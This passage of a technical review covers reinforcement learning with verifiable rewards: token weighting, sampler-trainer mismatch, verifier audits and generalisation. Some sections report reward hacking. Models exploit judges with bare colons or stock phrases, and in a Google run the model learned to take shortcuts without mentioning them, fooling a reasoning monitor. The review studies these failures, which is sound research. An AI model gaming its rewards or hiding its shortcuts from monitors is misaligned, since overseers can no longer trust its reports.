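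Huang and colleagues also stopped the model from sampling unlikely tokens during training by using top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level. Even a level of 0.95 substantially reduced accuracy, and lower levels reduced it further. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar drop at 0.95 on Python problems. These results show that the model needs to sample unlikely tokens. They don't show how much weight each token should get, because top-p sampling removes whole lines of reasoning from the rollouts, while reweighting doesn't change them.

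### Rewarded and failed rollouts

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, separate the cases by the sign of the advantage and the probability of the token. Their dividing line adapts to the context. It is the sum of the squared probabilities,

$$C=\sum_j p_j^2$$

If one token has a probability of 90% and two others have 5% each, C is 0.815. If ten tokens are equally likely, C is 0.1. A sampled token counts as likely if its probability is at least C and unlikely otherwise.

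The sum C also appears in the formula for how an update changes the tokens that the model did not sample. For a small step η and advantage A, the probability of such a token i changes by

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta A\,p_i\,(C-p_s-p_i)$$

Rewarding an unlikely token can therefore raise the probability of other unlikely tokens. In the 90-5-5 example, rewarding one of the 5% tokens also raises the other about 40% as much, and the 90% token loses probability to both.

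To see the effect of each case, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on math problems four times, each time using only one kind of token.

| Rollout | Tokens used | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Likely | Fell | Stable, but improvement soon stopped |
| Rewarded | Unlikely | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Failed | Likely | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
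| Failed | Unlikely | Fell | Improved early, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text |

The entropy results match the two-token example, in which the pushes from common and rare tokens cancel only if training uses both. They also suggest that clipping the updates from failed rollouts too tightly risks raising entropy. Probability ratios vary more for unlikely tokens, so a tight lower limit mostly removes those tokens and leaves the updates that push probability away from likely ones.

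YSS and colleagues tested this with SmolLM3-3B on OTT-QA, a set of questions that require searching text and tables. Tightening the lower clipping limit did not reduce entropy, and training collapsed. The entropy result agrees with the finding in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy. Further examples with two other models are harder to interpret, because a smaller value of the limit is stricter in the main text but a larger value is stricter in the examples' caption. The standard formula matches the main text.

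The paper's own method, WAPO, drops every token in failed rollouts and keeps every token in rewarded ones. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on four datasets with three models. On OTT-QA, WAPO beat the next-best stable method by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B, but after training on mathematics, the same model scored 38.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.1% for GRPO. The GRPO and DAPO baselines used an upper clipping limit of 9, which lets a token become ten times as likely before clipping applies, so these comparisons may not carry over to ordinary settings.

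### Stray tokens in correct answers

WAPO gives full weight to unlikely tokens in rewarded rollouts. Two other groups consider these tokens a main cause of instability. They argue that a correct answer can contain stray words or broken formulas that contributed nothing to the result, and that training reinforces them along with the reasoning.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout from Qwen3-4B-Base that contains a damaged formula, Korean text and the word "Daisy" before it reaches the right answer. It was the only success in a group of eight, so the stray tokens received the maximum advantage of 2.65.

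A token with 1% probability is more likely to be an accident of sampling when the model gave another token 99% than when it spread its probability over many tokens, where the 1% token may be a reasonable alternative.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. It ignores tokens in rewarded rollouts that have both low probability and low entropy at their position, about 0.01% of all tokens. When it instead ignored every low-probability token in those rollouts, entropy collapsed and performance fell, as the two-token example predicts.

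Liu and colleagues also argue that such tokens have especially large gradients, but the difference is small. The squared length of the gradient at the logits is $1-2p_s+C$, where $p_s$ is the sampled token's probability and $C$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. For a token with 1% probability, the length is about 1.0 if it is one of 100 equally likely tokens and 1.4 if another token has the other 99%. The stronger argument for ignoring these tokens is that they're probably mistakes.

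On six mathematics benchmarks with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, STAPO outperformed three other methods by an average of 11.49% with unrestricted sampling. The improvement was 3.73% when the evaluation used a lower temperature and top-p sampling at 0.9, which already avoid most unlikely tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making unlikely tokens rarer at test time, which a user can also do by changing the sampling settings.

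TACO, the method of Lou and colleagues, reduces the credit for suspicious tokens without removing it. If H is the entropy at a position, it flags a token in a rewarded rollout when

$$p < \alpha\,e^{-H}$$

and multiplies its advantage by

$$1-\lambda\left(1-\frac{p}{\alpha e^{-H}}\right)$$

With TACO's usual settings of α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.1% keeps 19% of its credit when the model is almost certain of another token, and essentially all of it when ten tokens are about equally likely. TACO does not adjust failed rollouts.

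The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with three training runs per setting.

| Model | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6 | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.7 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.0 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 48.4 | – | – | 51.1 |

TACO scored 2.6 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO with every model. GRPO's MATH-500 score of 82.97 and its standard deviation are identical for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo 3 7B. This suggests a copying error, but correcting it is unlikely to change the overall pattern. In runs twice the usual length, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

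In an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TACO averaged 33.1 on the same benchmarks. Removing all credit from the flagged tokens gave 30.7, about the same as GRPO, and using probability without entropy gave 30.9. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave only 27.6, three points below GRPO. This drop is surprisingly large and may be partly due to a single unlucky run.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses probability alone to separate useful tokens from noise. It found that, among unlikely tokens, those that open a new line of reasoning are more probable on average than irrelevant ones. Its method filters out the least likely tokens and keeps training from eliminating the rest. This kept training stable for about 3,000 steps and raised accuracy by 2.66 points over the baselines.

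### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A token's probability may also be wrong. Most training programs use one piece of software, the inference engine, to sample rollouts quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This discrepancy is called the training-inference mismatch.

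The standard correction is to multiply each token's gradient by k = p/q, where p is its probability in the training engine and q its probability in the inference engine. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give the token. Disagreements of the same size in log-odds have very different effects. If ε is 1, k is 1.02 for a token at 99% but 2.55 for a token at 10%.

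In ordinary dense models, ε stays close to zero. It can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts, which affects every later layer. This gives ε a heavy tail. In one mixture-of-experts model after training, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was 7.07, but the average of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which affects the variance of the update, was 9.2 million. The factor 1−p reduces this considerably, but Yu and colleagues' bound on the error of the exact correction is still more than 20 times the bound on the variance without correction.

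Nearly all the variance, 99.96%, came from ratios above 1. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratios of sampled unlikely tokens tend to be below 1. This happens because the inference engine samples a rare token more often when a rounding error has inflated its probability. The two findings are compatible because the average ratio over the engine's samples must equal 1, so a few very large ratios balance many that are slightly too small.

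### Truncation, masking and calibration

Because the exact ratio is so variable, most methods accept some bias to reduce the variance:

- Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces k with a cap C when k is larger, so it gives too little weight to tokens that the inference engine underestimates.
- Masking methods such as IcePop set the weight to zero when k falls outside a fixed interval, so those tokens teach the model nothing.
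- Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses a cap that depends on the token's probability, $\min(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p))$, with λ = 2.3.

The next table applies two of the caps to two hypothetical tokens.

| Training engine | Inference engine | ε | Exact ratio | TIS, C = 2 | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.69 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 99% | 80% | 3.21 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.02 |

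The engines disagree more about the second token in log-odds, but only the first token exceeds the fixed cap. TIS therefore concentrates its bias on unlikely tokens, while CIS spreads its bias more evenly. On one measure of gradient error, the total bias was 0.0064 for CIS and 0.0078 for TIS.

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and scored them on five mathematics benchmarks, with three runs per setting.

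| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average on each of the three models, but it led the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as repeated runs vary. The exact ratio did better than no correction on two of the three models, so its variance did less harm than the bound suggests. Higher numerical precision, which reduces the mismatch, scored barely higher than no correction on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

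Caps that are too tight can ruin training. On the same model, TIS with a cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS, but the average fell to 8.9. Raising very small weights to about one half or more gave an even lower average of 6.0. Yu and colleagues take this as a reason not to change small ratios. That can't be the full explanation, because training without any correction gives the same tokens a weight of 1 and still reached 31.0.

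*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) adds a different fix for mixture-of-experts models, Routing Replay, which reuses the recorded choice of experts. In its experiments, importance correction, clipping and Routing Replay all stabilised training. Once training was stable, the same starting model reached similar final performance across recipes. This suggests that the choice of correction matters less than whether training avoids collapse.

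### Pruning the vocabulary

Li and colleagues remove the least likely tokens from both sampling and training. At each position, the model can use only tokens that are at least $e^{-13}$ (about 1/440,000) times as likely as the most likely token. The sampling and training engines then both rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The method trains the model on a slightly different objective. For rewards of 0 or 1, the average reward under the restricted and unrestricted models differs by at most $T(1-Z)$, where $T$ is the length of the rollout and $Z$ is the smallest share of probability kept at any position. This bound is too loose to be of much use for long rollouts. If a position loses one ten-thousandth of its probability, the bound for 16,384 tokens is 1.6, but the difference can never exceed 1. The actual difference is probably much smaller, because the unrestricted model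 rarely samples the excluded tokens.

In a test with Qwen3-14B-Base, training without a correction soon collapsed, and training with TIS had a persistent mismatch. Pruning kept the mismatch stable. Pruning combined with masking scored 26.55% higher on AIME 2025 than the best checkpoint of the uncorrected run, which is a weak baseline because that run collapsed early.

This result is consistent with the damage from top-p sampling at 0.95, which can remove much more likely tokens than pruning does. Where the model gives one token a probability of 96%, top-p sampling removes every alternative, even one at 3%, while pruning would keep any alternative above about two in a million.

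### Smaller steps and tool use

*Beyond Precision* (2026) takes a rival view, stated in its full title, that the mismatch is an optimisation problem and simple learning-rate scheduling fixes it. A lower learning rate limits the damage from each bad update, though it does not remove rounding errors. Yu and colleagues regard scheduling as a remedy for a different mechanism that could in principle be combined with their own method. Neither they nor Li and colleagues compared their method with a learning-rate schedule, so it's unclear how much either correction would add to scheduling.

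Tool use over several turns is another source of unlikely tokens. The model did not write the text that a program or search engine returns, and this text can lead it into unfamiliar contexts. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, report that the model then produces improbable tokens, that the problem worsens with each turn, and that gradients eventually explode.

A token's low probability alone cannot make the gradient explode at the logits, because the gradient's norm there is at most √2 times the token's weight. The weight must also be large, as it was in the collapses that *How Low Can You Go* traced to unclipped ratios in failed rollouts.

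*SimpleTIR* discards every rollout with a "void turn", in which the model produces neither a code block nor a final answer. Xue and colleagues report that this stabilised training. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with this method scored 50.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1 for a model trained without tools. This comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because only the first model could run code.

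### Which unlikely tokens to keep

The strongest evidence is for continuing to sample unlikely tokens during training. Two groups found large losses when they excluded tokens in the bottom 5% of the probability at each position. Unlikely tokens should also keep their full weight where the model is uncertain, because they are its main source of alternatives, and entropy collapsed when they received no credit in rewarded rollouts.

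Reducing the credit for an unlikely token makes sense when the rollout succeeded and the model was confident about a different token. The gains are modest but consistent. In the one direct comparison, reducing the credit worked better than removing it. Failed rollouts need different treatment, because restricting only their unlikely tokens can raise entropy and destabilise training. Dropping failed rollouts is safer, but it lowered accuracy in one mathematics test.

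Extremely improbable tokens, such as those that vocabulary pruning removes, are the best candidates to drop. A loose cap on the mismatch ratio is also sensible, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

None of these rules can identify a false reward. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer in which every token was likely, that answer still gets full credit. The rules may also treat a step that a correct answer depends on as a mistake, if the step was unlikely and the model put most of its probability elsewhere.

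## Audits of verifiers and reports from real training runs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added errors to an accurate verifier at rates they chose. Audits measure the errors that ordinary verifiers make on their own. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that which kind of error a verifier mostly makes depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare responses with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct work, while test suites and language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong work.

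### Answer checkers

Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. However, the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct math answers on average, and only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that such a checker rejects. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in a version of Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two language models re-marked the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on 199. The true share is probably higher than 38.5%, because an answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it.

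That figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is much higher than the false negative rate, which is a share of the correct answers. The model gave about a million answers, and the checker accepted fewer than 800,000. If nearly all the accepted answers were correct, the checker rejected about 87,000 of 860,000 correct answers, or 10%. This is close to the 10.4% false negative rate that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

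The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

False negatives were more common during training. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard problems, and on average about 20% of all rollouts were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected every rollout for 50% of prompts, whereas the language-model judges rejected every rollout for 35%. GRPO therefore skipped a group that contained at least one correct solution for 15% of prompts.

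The choice of problems may have inflated these numbers. The team kept problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had passed one time in four. If the team used Prime Verifier to judge passes, some problems looked hard only because it rejected most of their correct answers. Any training program that selects prompts by measured difficulty could concentrate verifier errors in the same way.

By the end of training, about half of the problems had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that this share rose steadily because the model tried formats the checker could not recognize. But the share is cumulative and cannot fall, so its rise is not evidence that the error rate changed.

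Their remedy is to have a small language model recheck rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the average score from 51.82 to 54.46 and lengthened each training step by 6%. Rechecking only rejected answers can add false positives but cannot remove any, and according to the survey, the small model's false positive rate is unreported.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations checked the same reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. One checker also accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, which is consistent with a relative tolerance of one in 10,000.

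Such rewrites probably exaggerate the effect on training, because a model writes most of its answers in a few familiar forms. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applied four rule-based verifier configurations to 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Switching between any two configurations changed the sign of at least one rollout's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

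That count omits groups that produce an update under only one of the two configurations. Rewards were equal in 67.0% of groups under exact matching and in 64.8% under the most flexible configuration, so at least 2.2% of groups are of this kind. Agreement between rule-based checkers is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they can make the same mistakes.

### Test suites and judges

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, lowered measured pass@k by as much as 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair real software, an automated attacker with several attempts got a wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks with a loophole that a deliberate search can find. A model in ordinary training may find fewer loopholes, or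 may find one that works on many tasks.

Adding tests to catch incorrect solutions can also make a verifier reject correct ones. When language models wrote such tests, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

Formal proofs have a similar weakness. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or program must first translate the problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. An audit of five Lean benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

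Language-model judges make both kinds of error. The table gives some of the error rates in the survey. A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an open-ended answer.

| Verifier | Material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Reference answers and altered copies | 2.0% | 39.2% |
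| Weak judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

On MATH-500, Youden's J is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. A model-based verifier can also err mainly by rejecting correct answers, as AceMath-7B-RM does.

Many of the false positives are easy to trigger, and some judges approved a response containing only a colon. Responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

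Models find these weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94.26% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, ten runs on MATH differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Retraining the judge on the phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

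A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also a poor predictor of how well it trains a model. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, a common rule-based checker, yet using xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Errors that cluster and drift

An error rate measured over a whole dataset hides how the errors are grouped. The within-group correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier comes from Xin, who converts it into an effective number of independent verdicts:

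$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1+7\times 0.530} \approx 1.70$$

Here k is the group size and ρ is the correlation. Eight verdicts on one problem give about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 verdicts on separate problems. This equivalence doesn't necessarily apply to the rollouts' effect on the update. If the checker rejects eight correct answers for the same formatting reason, the group contributes no update, so it doesn't mislead the model.

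The correlation depends on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.09 for those with a trailing space, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A plausible reason is that a stray space appears in only some rollouts, whereas a square root in the correct answer appears in all of them.

Problem difficulty could produce part of the correlation. The checker has no correct answers to reject when the model never solves a problem, but it can produce eight false negatives at once on an easy problem with an awkward answer. Xin does not separate the two explanations. A preliminary estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model was higher (0.657) but came from only 6,500 groups.

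Verifier errors can also change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from different models, not from stages of one training run.

Some measurements track reward errors over a single run. When training used the majority answer in each group as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

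Gupta and Joshi call drift a hypothesis for checkers with a trusted answer key. Xin cites a result consistent with this hypothesis, that rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often when they come from stronger models, whose formatting is more varied.

### Gaps in the evidence

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. This lack of variety is a serious problem because Qwen2.5-Math models have memorised parts of common benchmarks and can improve even with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that several central results depend on one random seed or on one pairing of model and judge.

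There is even less evidence for defences. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. For agents that carry out long tasks, the survey found audits of the verifiers but no training studies.

Some of the survey's conclusions also go beyond its evidence. It bases advice about choosing verifiers on the claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. That claim comes from Rad and colleagues' code experiment, but their own equation predicts the opposite on prompts that the model mostly solves.

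### Collapse from a few mismatched tokens

Reports from model developers can show that a problem occurs outside small experiments, but they seldom establish its cause, since that requires repeating the run with one thing changed, which can take a great deal of compute. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026), a single training step took about four hours on 256 A100 processors once answers averaged about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a control run of 100 steps would use more than 100,000 processor-hours.

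*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports a collapse while training a model to answer questions about images. Policy entropy rose along with the mismatch between the training and inference engines, the rollouts filled with garbled text, and the reward fell. The team traced the collapse to rollouts in which the two engines gave one or a few tokens very different probabilities. The inference engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training engine gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same rollout, the average difference was around 0.001.

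Truncated importance sampling and a related correction delayed the collapse by only a few steps. This may be because they reduce the weight of the odd token but not of the garbled text after it. The odd token's exact ratio is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so a correction removes nearly all of its weight. The later tokens follow a token to which the training engine assigns a very low probability, but their own ratios can be close to 1, which leaves their weight almost unchanged.

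Averaging the ratios over the whole rollout does not help either. If one token in a 1,000-token rollout has a ratio of 0.025 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is still 0.996.

The team therefore discards whole rollouts. One filter removes a rollout if the two probabilities of any token differ by more than a fixed threshold. The other removes a rollout if its entropy is a set number of standard deviations above the batch average. With the filters in place, the reward rose steadily.

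The probability filter removes long rollouts more often than short ones. If one token in 100,000 has a mismatch above the threshold, the filter discards about 1% of 1,000-token rollouts and about 10% of 10,000-token ones. This could bias training towards short answers, although the effect is small when mismatches are this rare.

The comparison with the failed corrections gives good reason to filter, but the cause is still partly unclear. Entropy, gradient size and mismatch rose together, so it is hard to tell which came first. The two filters were also not tested separately in this comparison, so one of them might have been enough.

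It's also unclear whether the collapse happened at full scale. The main model has 68.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, but the scores after reinforcement learning come from a version built on Qwen-7B. A collapse in that version would be surprising because Qwen-7B is a dense model, and Yu and colleagues found only small mismatches in dense models, compared with large ones in mixture-of-experts models.

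### Answers that run too long

Length limits also cause reward errors in real runs. Training programs usually cut off an answer at the limit and mark it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Gupta and Joshi cite DAPO's finding that this penalty acts as reward noise. They also cite the AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 report, which found that ignoring cut-off answers helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. A short limit probably cuts off more solutions that would have succeeded.

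Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty but made it gradual. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, with most runs on 256 or 512 processors. With a fixed limit of 90,000 tokens, a correct program just under the limit earned 1 and one just over it earned 0. They replaced this with a limit drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens. A correct solution of length ℓ in that range then has an average reward of

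$$\frac{90{,}000-\ell}{30{,}000}$$

so a solution of 75,000 tokens earns the reward half the time. Wrong programs still earn nothing at any length.

The random limit deliberately adds false negatives that become more frequent as solutions get longer, yet it gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens. The randomness probably did not cause this gain, since a fixed reward that fell at the same rate with length would also favour shorter solutions, without the added variance.

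The same project measured how well a large model judges programs. At the start of its training as a judge, the model recognised about 96% of correct programs, but only 78% of the programs it accepted were correct. Reinforcement learning on about 160,000 candidate programs raised that 78% to 89% and left the share of correct programs it recognised about the same. The labels came from unit tests, so the judge may also have learned the tests' mistakes.

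### A penalty on the wrong text

Google has documented a reward error in one of its own training runs, with a second run for comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

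During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

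This error was systematic, so the model could learn to escape part of the penalty by leaving out the incriminating words and still taking the shortcut. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In the comparison run, which hid the reasoning, the amount of language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. This is stronger evidence than most accounts of failed runs offer, but it comes from one pair of runs that were comparable, not identical. It supports a conclusion about what the model wrote, but the rise in shortcuts needs a separate explanation. Reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common whenever they earn a reward, with or without a penalty on the reasoning.

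## Performance on tasks outside the training distribution

Nearly all the results so far come from tasks of the kind the model trained on. Reward errors could also change how well it does other tasks, or how it behaves in situations that have nothing to do with training. Papers use "generalisation" and "out-of-distribution" for tests of three kinds:

- new problems of the same kind, such as another mathematics competition
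- other kinds of task, such as science questions after mathematics training
- behaviour in unrelated situations, such as deceiving a user after learning to cheat on coding tests

Papers differ on which tasks they call out-of-distribution. Kim uses the term for AIME 2024 and AMC when the model was trained on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues, who compared active and inactive wrong labels, and Plyusov and colleagues, who developed F-GRPO, count both competitions as in-distribution.

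| Study | Training tasks | Other tests | Kind of test | Added reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Mathematics | AIME 2024, AMC 2023 | New problems of the same kind | No |
| Plyusov and colleagues | Mathematics | IFEval, SynLogic, GPQA | Other kinds of task | No |
| Plyusov and colleagues | SynLogic | Mathematics, IFEval, GPQA | Other kinds of task | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | ARC-C, GPQA, MMLU-Pro | Other kinds of task | Yes |
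| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | ARC-C | Other kinds of task | Yes |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. SynLogic contains logic puzzles, ARC-C contains school science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

Researchers studying reward noise rarely test models on tasks outside the training distribution. Gupta and Joshi list the outcomes of 16 studies that trained models with faulty verifiers, and they mention an effect outside the training task only for the study by Cai and colleagues.

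### New competitions

Kim trained models on MATH problems with GRPO and with MC-GRPO, which replaces the group mean with the median. With two rollouts per prompt, MC-GRPO scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 16.7%. With four rollouts, the scores were 20.0% and 13.3%. On AMC 2023, MC-GRPO scored 72.5% and GRPO 67.5% at both group sizes.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so each of the four gaps equals two problems. If the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of each gap is about 10 points, which is larger than the gaps. All four favour MC-GRPO, but they come from only two pairs of training runs, tested on the same 70 problems.

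### Science questions after noisy mathematics training

Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with noisy rewards and no correction. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi, the model then scored 43.9 on ARC-C, which is not a mathematics test, compared with 73.9 for a model they do not identify. Gupta and Joshi call this a loss of general capability, but they do not give the noise rate.

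If 73.9 is the score after training with clean rewards, the 30-point difference measures the harm caused by noise. If it is the score before training, the difference also includes any harm caused by the training itself. If it comes from a run with corrected rewards, the difference measures how much the correction helped. The result therefore suggests that noisy rewards may harm performance on tasks outside the training distribution, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

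Yang and colleagues' experiments are more informative, although they include no run with entirely correct labels. Problems with inactive labels, which the model almost never produces, contribute almost no update, so training with 50% inactive labels is close to training on only the correctly labeled half of the problems. Training with 50% active labels uses the same number of correct labels but also rewards wrong answers. Comparing the two runs gives a rough estimate of the effect of those rewards.

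The table shows average scores on ARC-C, GPQA-diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and MMLU-Pro after ordinary GRPO training. The last two columns show how many points lower the model with active labels scored.

| Model and share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active | Gap on these tasks | Gap on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 10% | 60.9 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 30% | 58.0 | 52.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
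| Qwen3-4B-Base, 50% | 57.2 | 49.1 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 70% | 54.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 90% | 51.8 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 50%, 4,000 problems | 59.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 50% | 54.8 | 46.4 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 50% | 31.6 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The model with active labels did worse in all eight comparisons, and in seven of them the gap was larger than on mathematics. With half the labels wrong, the two 4-billion-parameter models differed by 0.6 points on mathematics and 8.1 points on the other tasks.

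Active labels always match one of the model's answers, so more groups produce an update in these runs, and the model may move further from its starting point. Some of the gap could come from that extra movement, whatever its direction.

Even so, noisy training usually improved the models on the other tasks, though by less than training with correct rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.7 before training, and only the run with 90% active labels ended below that.

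### What the science scores measure

Training on mathematics problems with TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority answer and uses no labels, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on ARC-C, a test of school science, from 35.8 to 86.9. A gain this large is odd, because the model can't have learned that much science from mathematics problems.

A more likely explanation is that the untrained model often failed to state its answer in a form the scorer could read. It scored 14.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model from the same family, scored even lower than the smaller model on ARC-C, at 28.8%. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly, the model's scores will rise on any test that requires this.

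Noise could then lower the scores by disrupting the same habit, without removing any knowledge. This might also explain part of the loss on ARC-C that Cai and colleagues found. Counting the answers that the scorer could not read would help separate the two explanations.

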